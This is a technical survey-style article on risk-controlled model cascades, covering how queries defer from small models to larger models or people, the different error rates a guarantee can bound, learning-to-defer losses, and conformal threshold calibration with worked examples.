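# Risk-controlled cascades: passing queries from small models to larger models or people with a guaranteed error rate

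## What a cascade is and which error rate a guarantee covers

A cascade is an ordered series of models, possibly ending with a person, in which each stage either answers a query or passes it to the next. Cheaper models come first, so most easy queries never reach the expensive stages. A risk-controlled cascade adds a statistical guarantee. Its operator chooses the highest acceptable error rate, uses labelled examples to set the cascade's thresholds, and gets a proof that the error rate on future queries will stay below that limit. The proof depends on assumptions, and "error rate" and "stay below" each have more than one meaning in the literature, so a 5% guarantee can mean quite different things for two systems.

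### How a query moves through a cascade

The query goes first to the cheapest model, which writes an answer. A scoring rule then gives the answer a deferral score, which should be high when the answer is likely to be right. The cascade compares this score with a threshold the operator set beforehand. If the score reaches the threshold, the cascade returns the answer to the user and stops. Otherwise it defers, passing the query to the next stage, where the same steps repeat. *Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) writes the rule for two models as r(x) = 1 when s(x) < t, where x is the query, s the score, t the threshold, and r(x) = 1 means "defer".

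*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) describes a cascade that read financial headlines and said which way the gold price was moving. The small model GPT-J answered first, and the cascade kept its answer if the score was above 0.96. Otherwise a second model, J1-L, answered, and the cascade kept that answer if the score was above 0.37. GPT-4 answered the remaining queries. The cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate. The thresholds came from a search for the best average accuracy within a budget, which does not limit the error rate on new queries.

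A router picks a model from the query alone, before any model has answered, whereas a cascade waits for an answer and judges it. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) makes the same distinction. Many systems use both. Routing avoids generating a small model's answer that nobody will use, but it has less information for choosing a model. According to *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024), routing works well when one can predict a model's quality beforehand, and cascading works well when one can judge the answer afterwards.

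In plain abstention, which machine-learning papers call a reject option, a single model may decline to answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a predictor paired with a rejector, where the user receives either the prediction or an empty result. In a cascade, a declined query goes to a larger model or a person, so declining too readily wastes money instead of leaving people without answers.

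Cascades differ in what they do with a query when no model's answer is accepted. *BalanceRAG* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2026) has a language model answer first unaided and then with retrieved documents, and returns nothing if both attempts look doubtful. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) hands such queries to a human expert. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) returns the most confident of the rejected answers, which matters for the error rates below.

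The ideas behind these cascades are much older than language models. Hendrickx and colleagues date the reject option to papers by Chow and Hellman in 1970, while *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) traces it to Chow's work of 1957. In 2017 Geifman and El-Yaniv added a risk guarantee to selective classification, the modern name for prediction with a reject option. Learning to defer followed in 2018, in response to the complaint that rejection ignored the experts who would decide the rejected cases. FrugalGPT applied cascades to commercial language models in 2023. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) certified a cascade of language models that judge other models' writing. BalanceRAG, the framework of Sun and colleagues, and the method in *Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li) followed in 2026.

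### Three error rates from the same thousand queries

Suppose 1,000 queries arrive at a cascade made of a small model, a large model and a group of people.

| Stage | Queries received | Queries answered | Wrong answers | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 1,000 | 600 | 18 | 3% |
| Large model | 400 | 300 | 24 | 8% |
| People | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10% |

The two models answer 900 of the 1,000 queries, so coverage, the share of all queries that the model stages answer, is 90%. Between them they give 18 + 24 = 42 wrong answers. From here there are three reasonable ways to state an error rate:

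- The accepted-error rate is the share of all queries that receive a wrong answer accepted by a model stage: 42/1,000 = 4.2%.
- The selective error rate is the share of wrong answers among the queries that the model stages answer: 42/900 = 4.7%.
- The total error rate is the share of all queries answered wrongly by anyone, including the last stage and any fallback: (42 + 10)/1,000 = 5.2%.

The accepted-error rate equals coverage times the selective error rate, here 0.9 × 4.67% = 4.2%. The total error rate equals the accepted-error rate plus the share of queries that the models pass on, multiplied by the error rate on those queries, here 4.2% + 0.1 × 10% = 5.2%.

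The target level α is the highest error rate the user will accept. At α = 5%, the cascade meets the target on the accepted-error rate and the selective error rate but misses it on the total error rate. At α = 4.5%, the same cascade meets the target only on the accepted-error rate.

Coverage cannot exceed 100%, so a selective error rate below α means the accepted-error rate is also below α. A total error rate below α implies the same, because accepted errors are a subset of all errors. Neither implication holds in reverse. If the people in the example got 20 of their 100 queries wrong instead of 10, the total error rate would rise to 6.2% and the other two rates would not change. The total error rate can also be low when the models are wrong on half the queries they keep, if they keep only a few and people answer the rest carefully.

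Low coverage causes the most trouble. Sun and colleagues illustrate it with a stage that accepts 10 of 100 queries and gets two of them wrong. Scaled up to a whole cascade, that means 100 machine answers out of 1,000 queries, 20 of them wrong. The accepted-error rate is 2%, less than half the figure in the running example, yet a user holding one of those machine answers faces a one-in-five chance that it is wrong. In general, an accepted-error rate of at most α allows a selective error rate as high as α divided by coverage. With α at 5% that is 5.6% at a coverage of 90%, and 50% at a coverage of 10%. A cascade that accepts nothing at all has a perfect accepted-error rate of zero. (Its selective error rate is undefined, since there are no answers to divide by.)

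The main reason to use the accepted-error rate is that it can be added across stages. Every stage's errors have the same denominator, so the small model's 1.8 percentage points and the large model's 2.4 sum to 4.2. An operator can split an error budget across stages and check which stage exceeds its share. The selective rates of 3% and 8% have no useful sum, but they show that an answer from the large model is more than twice as likely to be wrong as one from the small model, a difference the pooled rate of 4.7% hides. This need not mean that the large model is worse, since it only receives queries that the small model declined.

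Errors can be heavily concentrated among the declined queries. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a small model got 7.31% of 1,218 test prompts wrong. The 975 answers it was most confident about included 25 errors, which is 2.56% of those answers (the selective error rate) and 2.05% of all prompts (the accepted-error rate). It got about 64 of the other 243 prompts wrong, or roughly 26%. The total error rate would depend on which model or person answers those 243 prompts instead.

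Fallback answers can cause a similar gap. Sun and colleagues tested a variant of their cascade, one without a formal guarantee, on 300 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. Its accepted-error rate was 9.33%, or 28 wrong answers, but its final accuracy was 86.67%, or 40 wrong answers. The other 12 wrong answers came from the fallback. No stage had accepted them, so they did not count toward the accepted-error rate, but the user still received them. Dou and colleagues describe their result as an accuracy guarantee, but their theorem also bounds only the probability that an answer is both accepted and wrong. It does not cover answers returned after the last model has failed to commit.

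When the last stage is a model that must answer every query it receives, as GPT-4 did in the headlines example, coverage is 100% and the three rates are equal. Otherwise, someone deciding whether to trust a machine answer needs the selective error rate. A hospital or bank that is liable for every decision, whether a model or a person made it, needs the total error rate, which also requires evidence of how often the people at the last stage are wrong.

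### What the guarantee is computed from

The operator doesn't know these rates in advance, so they estimate them on a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples kept apart from training and used to set or certify the thresholds. Applying the results to future queries relies on exchangeability, the assumption that swapping calibration examples with future queries would not change their joint distribution. Loosely, nothing about an item reveals whether it came from the calibration set or arrived later. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable, but calibration examples from last winter's customers and later queries from a new country probably are not.

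The calibration step is necessary because a confidence score has no fixed relation to an error rate. Accepting only answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.9 does not ensure that at most 10% of them will be wrong. Jung and colleagues tested this with models that judged which of two summaries was better. They counted a disagreement with the majority of human annotators as an error, and their target was at least 90% agreement among the cases judged. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, accepting GPT-4's verdict whenever its confidence reached 0.9 met the target in 42% of runs, and the same rule in a cascade of three models met it in none. Choosing a threshold for a single model because its observed error on the calibration set was under 10% met the target in 47.5% to 79% of runs, depending on the model. That rule makes no allowance for the chance that the observed error is lower than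 the true error. The certified cascade met the target in 90.8% of runs, at a coverage of 55.7%.

### On average, or with high probability

The 90.8% is close to the 90% that Jung and colleagues asked for when they set the failure probability δ to 10%. δ is the chance, over the draw of the calibration set, that the guarantee fails. Let R be the true error rate of the deployed cascade, whose thresholds were chosen using a given calibration set. A high-probability guarantee bounds R with probability at least 1 − δ: P(R ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ. An expectation guarantee bounds the error rate averaged over calibration sets and future queries: E[R] ≤ α. R can be any of the three error rates, as long as the method's proof covers it.

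Suppose 100 companies each collect their own calibration set from the same source and follow the same procedure, with α = 5%. Under an expectation guarantee, 50 of them could have a true error rate of 3% and the other 50 a rate of 7%. The average is 5%, so the guarantee holds even though half the companies are over the limit. Under a high-probability guarantee with δ = 10%, about 90 or more of the 100 would be at or below 5%, but the guarantee doesn't limit how far over the remaining ten or so could be. In the worst case, with 90 companies at 5% and ten at 100%, the average would be 14.5%, so a high-probability guarantee does not imply an expectation guarantee at the same α.

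Each company has only one calibration set and will usually use the result for some time. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that the expectation guarantee therefore makes practical sense only for someone who keeps recalibrating on fresh data. They studied prediction sets, which are lists of candidate answers built to contain the true one 90% of the time on average. With ten examples each, 19% of calibration sets produced lists that contained the true answer less than 85% of the time.

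A short calculation gives nearly the same figure. With ten examples and a 90% target, the method sets its threshold at the largest of the ten calibration scores. The true success rate falls below 85% exactly when all ten scores are in the lowest 85% of the score distribution, which has probability 0.85¹⁰, or 19.7%. The average success rate is still 10/11, about 91%, so the expectation guarantee holds. With 200 examples, the success rate no longer fell below 85% in the experiment. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) covers the general case, in which the success rate follows a Beta distribution that narrows as the calibration set grows.

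Even with large calibration sets, the error rate varies from one set to another. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) bounded the average share of polyp pixels that a medical imaging model misses, with α = 10% and 1,000 calibration images. Over 1,000 random splits, the measured rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If those results follow a bell curve, about 45% of the splits exceeded 10%. Some of that variation is noise from the finite test sets, but a method that keeps its average error just under the limit will often exceed the limit on individual splits.

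The published cascade guarantees differ on both counts, the error rate and the kind of bound:

| Work | Error rate bounded | Kind of guarantee | When every model has declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | Selective | High-probability | No verdict |
| Jia and colleagues | Selective | High-probability | No answer |
| Dou and colleagues | Accepted-error | Expectation | Last model's most frequent answer |
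| Sun and colleagues | Accepted-error | Expectation | Most confident answer already generated |

None of them bounds the total error rate. Both kinds of guarantee average over the whole stream of queries, so neither covers any particular query, and a cascade can satisfy either while doing badly on some recognisable group of questions.

The high-probability guarantee on the selective error rate is the more demanding combination, and it needs a lot of labelled data. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested it on eleven small models and two multiple-choice tests, with each model deferring to a person, 200 calibration questions per test and δ = 5%. Three of the 22 model-test pairs could be certified at an error limit of 20%, and none could at 10%. Qwen2.5-14B had a measured error rate of 8.1% while answering 99.8% of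 the science questions in the test set, but 200 labelled examples were too few to certify it at 10%.

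## The score that decides when to defer, and how it is learned

A threshold can keep a cascade's error rate below its limit even when the deferral score is bad, but the cascade then has to pass on many queries that the small model would have answered correctly. The usual score is the small model's confidence in its own answer. Passing a query on is worthwhile only if the next stage is likely to do better, which this score doesn't measure.

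### The best rule for two stages

For a trained small model and a trained large model, let η₁(x) and η₂(x) be the respective probabilities that they answer query x correctly. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) look for the rule that makes the fewest errors while deferring at most a fixed share of queries. Under mild conditions, this is the same as minimising the number of errors plus a penalty c for each deferral. With c = 0.1, ten deferrals count as much as one error.

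With the charge in place, one can settle each query separately. Keeping the small model's answer has an expected loss of 1 − η₁(x). Deferring has an expected loss of 1 − η₂(x) + c. Deferring is therefore better exactly when

η₂(x) − η₁(x) > c.

No other rule has a lower total loss, because this one takes the option with the lower loss on every query. A wrong decision on x adds |η₂(x) − η₁(x) − c| to the loss. Mistakes on borderline queries therefore add little, and a score mostly needs to be right where the large model would help a lot or do real harm.

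Suppose c = 0.1 and two queries arrive. One is a blurred photograph, which the small model has a 20% chance of labelling correctly and the large model a 22% chance. The other is a photograph of a rare bird, for which the chances are 55% and 97%. Deferring gains 0.02 for the blurred photograph and 0.42 for the bird. Only the second gain exceeds c, so the best rule defers only the bird. A confidence threshold cannot do this, even if the small model's confidence equals its true chance of being right, because any threshold high enough to defer the bird at 55% also defers the blurred photograph at 20%. If only one query can be deferred, a confidence threshold will defer the blurred photograph.

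The best rule leaves the blurred photograph with the small model, even though that model's answer is wrong four times out of five. This minimises errors when some model has to answer, but an operator who has promised a low selective error rate would rather return nothing. A cascade that can abstain therefore needs both the gain, to decide whether to ask the next stage, and the confidence, to decide whether an answer is fit to return.

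### When the small model's confidence is enough

Confidence gives the best possible trade-off between errors and deferrals if ranking queries by η₁ and by η₁ − η₂ gives the same order. The simplest case is a large model that is equally reliable on every query. If it is right 95% of the time on each one, the best rule is to defer when η₁(x) < 0.95 − c, which is a confidence threshold. If the next stage is always right, the threshold is 1 − c, which is Chow's rule for the reject option.

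Jitkrittum and colleagues tested three situations in which the orders come apart. In one of them the second model was a specialist. The first model, a MobileNet V2, had learned all the classes of the image collection ImageNet, while the second, a larger EfficientNet B0, had learned from all the dog pictures and a varying share of the rest. When that share was 100%, confidence did about as well as a rule that compared both models' confidences. At 4% and 2%, confidence sent the dog specialist many pictures of other things, and the comparison did much better. (The comparison requires running the second model on every query, so it only measures how much room there is for improvement.)

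Label noise wasted deferrals in a different way. The researchers gave random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, another image collection. No model can predict a random label, so the small model's confidence on these images was low and the cascade deferred them to a larger model that did no better. In the remaining test, both models were trained on data in which some classes had 50 images instead of 500, then tested on equal numbers of images from each class. The larger model did better on the rare classes, but the small model's confidence did not identify the images where deferring would help.

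### Predicting the gain instead

Since running the large model on every query would defeat the purpose of a cascade, the gain has to be predicted from what the small model produces. Jitkrittum and colleagues run both models on held-out labelled examples and train a small network to predict one of three targets from the small model's output probabilities:

- whether the large model is right minus whether the small model is right, which is +1, 0 or −1;
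- the probability that the large model gives the true label minus the probability that the small model gives it;
- the large model's highest probability, from which the deferral rule then subtracts the small model's confidence.

Unlike with confidence, the cascade defers when such a score is high. The learned scores beat confidence when one model was a specialist, when labels were noisy, and when class frequencies shifted, but made little difference when both models were competent generalists. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) similarly combines the current model's confidence with an estimate of the next model's.

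Such a predictor doesn't help if the large model's errors follow no pattern visible in the small model's output. The best prediction is then a constant, and the rule depends only on the small model's confidence. The predictor can also overfit. In a version of the dog experiment where the second model had seen 8% of the other pictures, even a small network, with hidden layers of 64 and 16 units, improved deferral on its training data but not on the test data.

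A language model gives a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a cascade must combine these into a confidence score for the whole generated answer. Gupta and colleagues (2024) found that adding up the log-probabilities made the cascade defer long answers too often, while averaging them made it defer short ones too often. Quantiles, such as the probability of the least likely token, often worked better, but no single quantile worked on every task. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, the summed score produced a trade-off curve 13% worse than random deferral. A network trained on several quantiles to predict whether the large model is right and the small model is wrong was 15% better than random.

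Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, predict the gain from the internal activations of a language model. Their task is to sort messages sent to that model into high-stakes and low-stakes. The first stage is a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as its input, and the second is an expert, a language model that reads the message itself. For a message x with true label y, they define the delegation value as

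v(x, y) = P_expert(y | x) − P_probe(y | x).

This is the difference in true-label probabilities from the list above. It is positive when replacing the probe's score with the expert's moves the result toward the true label, and negative when it moves the result away. Computing it requires the true label, which a new message doesn't have. The researchers therefore computed it for 1,380 labelled examples and trained a second probe to predict it from the activations, using squared error as the loss.

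One example is a radiology report on a wrist, labelled low-stakes. The safety probe gave a probability of 0.05 that it was high-stakes, and the expert gave nearly 1, so the delegation value was −0.95. But the report ranked 24th in a batch of 128 by the probe's uncertainty, high enough to be sent to the expert under a 20% budget. The second probe predicted a delegation value of −0.66, so the cascade kept the safety probe's correct answer.

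The main baseline sends the most uncertain messages in each batch to the expert. With a budget of 35% of messages, Calibrate-Then-Delegate had the following advantage over this baseline, in percentage points. AUROC is the chance that a random high-stakes message scores higher than a random low-stakes one.

| Expert | Gain in AUROC | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (Gemma-3-27B, much better than the probe) | +4.0 | +2.8 |
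| Weak (Llama-3.2-1B, worse than the probe) | +4.4 | +6.6 |

The two methods also combined outputs differently. The uncertainty method averaged the probe's and the expert's outputs, while Calibrate-Then-Delegate replaced the probe's output with the expert's. Calibrate-Then-Delegate kept its advantage when both methods combined outputs in the same way, so the score accounts for much of it. The larger accuracy gain with the weak expert makes sense, because delegating to a weak expert can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The weak expert was worse than the probe on average on all four datasets. Even so, the messages picked by predicted value had a positive mean delegation value on every dataset, while those picked by uncertainty had a negative mean on two.

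The prediction is far from exact, with a rank correlation with the true delegation value of 0.33 for the strong expert and 0.57 for the weak one. Pona and colleagues also tried a simpler yes-or-no target, "the probe is wrong and the expert is right", which treats a harmful expert call the same as a useless one. With the weak expert and a 50% budget, the continuous target gave accuracy 3.8 points higher than the yes-or-no target. With the strong expert, the accuracies were similar.

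### Training the classifier and the deferral rule together

The methods so far keep the models fixed. Learning to defer trains a classifier and its deferral rule together, so that the classifier can be optimized for the cases it will keep. The next stage is called the "expert" and may be a person or a model. The expert may have information the classifier lacks, such as a doctor's findings from examining the patient. Training requires the expert's answer for each training example.

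Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the system loss on one example as

1[h(x) ≠ y] · 1[r(x) = 0] + 1[m ≠ y] · 1[r(x) = 1].

Here h(x) is the classifier's answer, m is the expert's answer and y is the true label. r(x) = 1 means "defer". The symbol 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The average of this loss is the error rate of the classifier and expert together. An operator can add a fee for consulting the expert.

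Minimising this loss directly is impractical. Neural networks learn by small adjustments in whatever direction lowers the loss, but a small adjustment usually changes no answer or deferral decision, so the loss stays the same. When an answer or decision does change, the loss jumps. Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate, a smooth loss whose minimum should lead to the same decisions.

Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as an extra class. For a problem with K classes, the network has K + 1 outputs, and the softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one: q₁ to q_K for the classes and q_defer for deferral. The system takes whichever option has the largest number. The surrogate is

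−log q_y − 1[m = y] · log q_defer.

The classification term, −log q_y, is the ordinary cross-entropy loss and falls as the true class gets a larger share. The deferral term is present only when the expert was right, and falls as deferral gets a larger share. When the expert was wrong, training only raises q_y, which lowers q_defer because the shares have a fixed sum. When the expert was right, one term favors a larger q_y and the other a larger q_defer, and the shares the model learns depend on the balance between them over many similar examples.

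To see where it settles, fix a query x and average the surrogate over the possible labels and expert answers. Class k's logarithm gets weight η_k(x), the probability that k is the true class. The deferral logarithm gets weight a(x), the probability that the expert is right. The class weights add up to 1, so all the weights together add up to 1 + a(x). A weighted sum of negative logarithms is smallest when the shares are proportional to the weights, so

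q_k = η_k(x) / (1 + a(x)) and q_defer = a(x) / (1 + a(x)).

The denominators are equal, so deferral has the largest share exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the most likely class. This is the earlier best rule with c = 0. For example, if three classes have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the expert is right 80% of the time, the classes' shares are 0.33, 0.17 and 0.06 and deferral's share is 0.44, so the system defers. If the expert is right half the time, the top class's share is 0.40 and deferral's is 0.33, so the classifier answers.

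One could instead train the classifier alone, estimate the expert's accuracy separately and compare it with the classifier's. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the same decisions as joint training. Mozannar and Sontag give an example where separate training fails for a simple model. The data contain two groups, the expert is perfect on the larger one, and the classifier can only separate classes with a straight line. Training the classifier alone fits one line to both groups, which separates the classes in neither. Joint training can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the line well to the smaller one.

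### Several experts, and models that are already trained

With several experts the system also has to choose among them. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, derive a surrogate for this case by rewriting the system loss. Let c_j be the cost of deferring to expert j, for instance 1 if that expert is wrong and 0 if right. They add one "defer to j" option per expert to the list of classes. For whatever option the system chooses, the loss then equals

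1[choice ≠ y] + Σ_j (1 − c_j) · 1[choice ≠ "defer to j"] + a constant.

When there is one expert and that expert is right, the constant is −1. Choosing the true class then gives 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, deferring gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and choosing a wrong class gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Each indicator is an ordinary classification error, so any standard smooth classification loss can replace it. Using the logistic loss with a single expert gives Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate.

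One-stage training trains the classifier and the deferral rule together. Two-stage training starts with a finished classifier and trains only the deferral rule. (These are stages of training, not stages of a cascade.) In two-stage training, the classifier counts as one of the experts, and the loss is the cost of whichever expert the rule picks. An operator who buys access to commercial language models cannot retrain them, so two-stage training is the realistic choice for most language-model cascades. The gain predictors described above are also two-stage methods.

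### What consistency means

A surrogate is useful only if lowering it also lowers the system loss. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) define three versions of that property.

Bayes-consistency means that if a sequence of predictors brings the surrogate loss down to the lowest value any function could reach, their system loss also approaches its lowest possible value. The calculation with the shares is the main step in the proof for Mozannar and Sontag's loss. However, the definition allows every possible function, while real training searches a limited set H, such as neural networks of one design.

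A surrogate is realizable H-consistent if minimising it over the limited set H finds a system with no errors whenever H contains one. Bayes-consistency does not guarantee this. Mao (2025) recounts in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* that the 2020 surrogate and the 2022 one-vs-all surrogate are both Bayes-consistent, but that Mozannar, Lang and colleagues showed in 2023 that neither is realizable H-consistent.

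An H-consistency bound applies before the limit. If the surrogate loss is within ε of its best value over H, the system loss is within some function of ε of its own best value, with corrections when H is too limited. For the logistic loss and one expert, the bound in the 2023 paper by Mao and colleagues is 2√2 · √ε when H is rich enough for the corrections to vanish. At ε = 0.01, that guarantees a system error rate within 28 percentage points of the best one. Guaranteeing a rate within one point would require an ε of about 0.0000125. Such bounds are good for comparing surrogates but of little use for predicting the error rate of a particular system. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) extends them to data that arrive in sequence while the available experts change.

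These results cover a single choice between answering and deferring. A cascade repeats this choice at every stage, and with three or more stages the best decision depends on everything that might follow. Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, work backwards from the last stage, where the expected loss is the chance of error. At each earlier stage, the cascade should defer if the cost of the next model plus the expected loss of proceeding optimally from there is lower than the chance of error from answering now. They prove that a smooth loss for training all the stages jointly is Bayes-consistent with this target. The proof assumes that the query and the current stage's information contain everything relevant from earlier stages, which may fail if a small model detects something that a larger one misses.

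### Flaws in the surrogates

Mao and colleagues (2025) introduced a surrogate for several experts that has all three properties. Systems trained with it were slightly more accurate on four image collections than those trained with two earlier surrogates. On photographs of house numbers, accuracy was 96.1%, against 95.9% and 95.8%, but the classifier answered only 27% of the queries itself, compared with 65% and 79% for the earlier surrogates. The experiment put no penalty on consulting an expert, so nothing in the loss favored using the classifier. If each call to an expert cost money, the three systems would cost very different amounts to run despite their nearly equal accuracy.

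A surrogate can also be consistent and still train badly. With several experts, the denominator in the formula for the shares is 1 plus the sum of their accuracies. For the three classes from before, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the gap between the two most likely classes is 0.3/1.8, or 0.17, with one expert who is right 80% of the time. With ten such experts it is 0.3/9, or 0.03. The order is still correct, but a network learning from limited data can easily get it wrong. In *When More Experts Hurt*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found this effect on ImageNet. As they added experts on different dog breeds, the accuracy of the whole system fell, even though the pool of experts became strictly better. Their remedy, PiCCE, keeps only one deferral term per example, for the correct expert with the highest score.

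*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that PiCCE creates a new problem. All the options share one softmax, so increasing the chosen expert's share reduces the share of every other option, including other experts who were also right. An expert with a small early lead tends to keep it, and a rare specialist may never be chosen. In a simulation built to test this, PiCCE never chose the specialist on the relevant cases.

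They trace most of these problems to making classes and experts compete for shares of the same total. The class probabilities must add up to one, but the experts' accuracies need not, since ten experts can all be right. Their "decoupled" loss uses a softmax for the classes and a separate yes-or-no prediction for each expert, namely whether that expert will be right. The system then compares the highest class probability with the highest expert probability. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures in ten classes, with simulated experts whose knowledge largely overlapped:

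| Training loss | System accuracy, 8 experts | System accuracy, 32 experts | Classifier's own accuracy, 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 91.8% | 91.9% | 90.8% |
| No deferral | 91.0% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| One-vs-all | 90.1% | 88.0% | 84.4% |
| PiCCE | 85.8% | 85.9% | 88.0% |
| Mozannar and Sontag's, extended to several experts | 81.5% | 71.2% | 87.2% |
| Mao and colleagues' 2025 loss | 70.3% | 70.3% | 10.5% |

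Deferral was worthwhile only with the decoupled loss. With the extended Mozannar-Sontag loss and 32 experts, the classifier alone was 87.2% accurate but the whole system was only 71.2% accurate, so most of the drop in accuracy came from deferring queries the classifier should have answered. The 2025 loss has the most complete set of consistency properties but performed worst, with a classifier at chance level. This loss depends only on the total share given to all acceptable options, so no term favours a better expert over a worse one. It also gives a very weak training signal when that total is small.

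These simulated experts were designed to expose the flaws. With answers from human annotators on the same kind of pictures, the decoupled loss reached 96.2%, and every other loss except the 2025 one was between 95.3% and 96.0%. Someone with a handful of human experts may notice little difference between these losses. Montreuil and colleagues also found that, when the classifier and the deferral rule are separate networks, training them in one stage or two changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, which is reassuring for cascades whose models can't be retrained.

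### From a consistent score to a certified error rate

Consistency means that, with unlimited training data, a method approaches the performance of the best possible system, but it does not limit the error rate. If the best combination of a classifier and an expert is wrong on 12% of queries, a consistent method will approach 12%, which does not help an operator whose target is 5%. With finite data the result will usually be somewhat worse, and the operator cannot tell by how much, because the best achievable loss is unknown.

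Certification does not require the learned score to be consistent or even informative. Once training stops, the score is a fixed function of the query, so each threshold on it defines a fixed cascade with one true error rate. On a calibration set of independent draws, the cascade errs on each query independently with probability equal to that rate. A statistical test can then establish, with a chosen failure probability, that the rate is below α. The same test could certify a cascade that uses a random score, but that cascade would have to defer far more often and might not reach the target at all.

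The calibration set has to be separate from the training data because the score was fitted to the training labels. In the dog experiment, the overfitted gain predictor did well on its training data, so a threshold chosen on that data would have given lower accuracy on new pictures than expected.

Pona and colleagues measured the test's effect over 500 random splits of the data, using their learned delegation score with the strong expert. The target was a total error rate of at most 20%, with a failure probability of 10%. When they accepted thresholds whose observed error was at most 20%, without a test, the cascade exceeded the limit in 43.6% of splits. With the test, it did so in 5.6%. The certified cascades consulted the expert on 45% of messages on average, compared with 21% for the untested ones. In 34% of splits, no threshold passed the test, so the operator would have had no certified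 cascade to deploy.

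## Setting one threshold with a guarantee

The simplest cascade to certify uses one threshold t to decide when a small model passes a query to a large model or a person. A lower threshold saves money but lets through more of the small model's mistakes, so the operator wants the lowest one that meets the guarantee. Two procedures can find it. Conformal risk control gives a guarantee in expectation and suits the accepted-error rate. Exact binomial tests, run in a fixed order, give a high-probability guarantee and can also handle the selective error rate.

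### Conformal risk control

The operator runs the small model on n labelled queries. For each candidate threshold, let m be the number of wrong answers that score at or above it. Conformal risk control picks the lowest threshold for which

(m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 calibration queries and α = 5%, this allows at most 49 accepted errors, since (49 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 5%. The threshold therefore goes just above the fiftieth-highest score among the small model's wrong answers. If the model made fewer than 50 mistakes, it can answer every query.

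The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the future query is an error. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the guarantee by comparing the operator with an imaginary one who also knows the future query's label. The imaginary operator pools all 1,000 queries and picks the lowest threshold with at most 50 accepted errors among them. That threshold doesn't depend on which query came last. Under exchangeability, the future query is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so it is one of those accepted errors with probability at most 5%.

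The real operator does not have the last label, so they allow for that query being an error. The real threshold gives at most 49 errors among the other 999 queries, and so at most 50 among all 1,000. It therefore meets the imaginary operator's condition too and cannot be lower than the imaginary threshold. Raising a threshold never turns a query into an accepted error, so the probability of an accepted error at the real threshold is at most 5%, as it is at the imaginary one.

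The argument holds for any score, even a random one. The rule also uses nearly all of the 5% allowance, and the average accepted-error rate is exactly 5% if the thousand queries always include at least 50 wrong answers and no scores tie. With 999 calibration queries, an individual operator's true rate has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, so just under half of operators end up above 5% and about one in ten above 5.9%.

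Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, applied the rule to language models that solve mathematics problems under a limit on output length. Their system withholds doubtful answers instead of passing them to a second model, but the calculation is the same. With 300 calibration problems and α = 6.5%, the rule allows 18 wrong answers to be accepted and predicts an average rate of 19/301, or 6.31%. The measured average over 2,000 random splits of the Omni-MATH benchmark was also 6.31%. When each of 36 settings (nine models, two length limits and two targets) was tested once, the measured rate met the target in 28. The eight misses are compatible with the guarantee, which holds only on average.

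The same experiments show that such a guarantee can also sharply reduce the number of correct answers. Before calibration, one model with 8 billion parameters answered 38.8% of the Omni-MATH test problems correctly and 41.8% wrongly. After calibration, it submitted correct answers to 18.0% and wrong answers to 6.5%. The accepted-error rate was on target, but the model submitted less than half as many correct answers as before, and 27% of its submitted answers were still wrong.

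### Errors that fall as the threshold rises

The last step of the proof works only if the error being counted never becomes more common as the threshold rises. Accepted errors meet this condition. So does a narrower event, in which the cascade keeps a wrong answer from the small model on a query that the large model would have got right. Call this an excess error. Bounding it also bounds the total error rate, because on every query

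1[cascade wrong] ≤ 1[large model wrong] + 1[excess error].

To check this, suppose the cascade is wrong. If the large model is wrong too, the first term on the right is 1. If the large model is right, the wrong answer must have come from the small model, so the query is an excess error and the second term is 1. Averaging over queries gives

total error rate ≤ large model's error rate + α.

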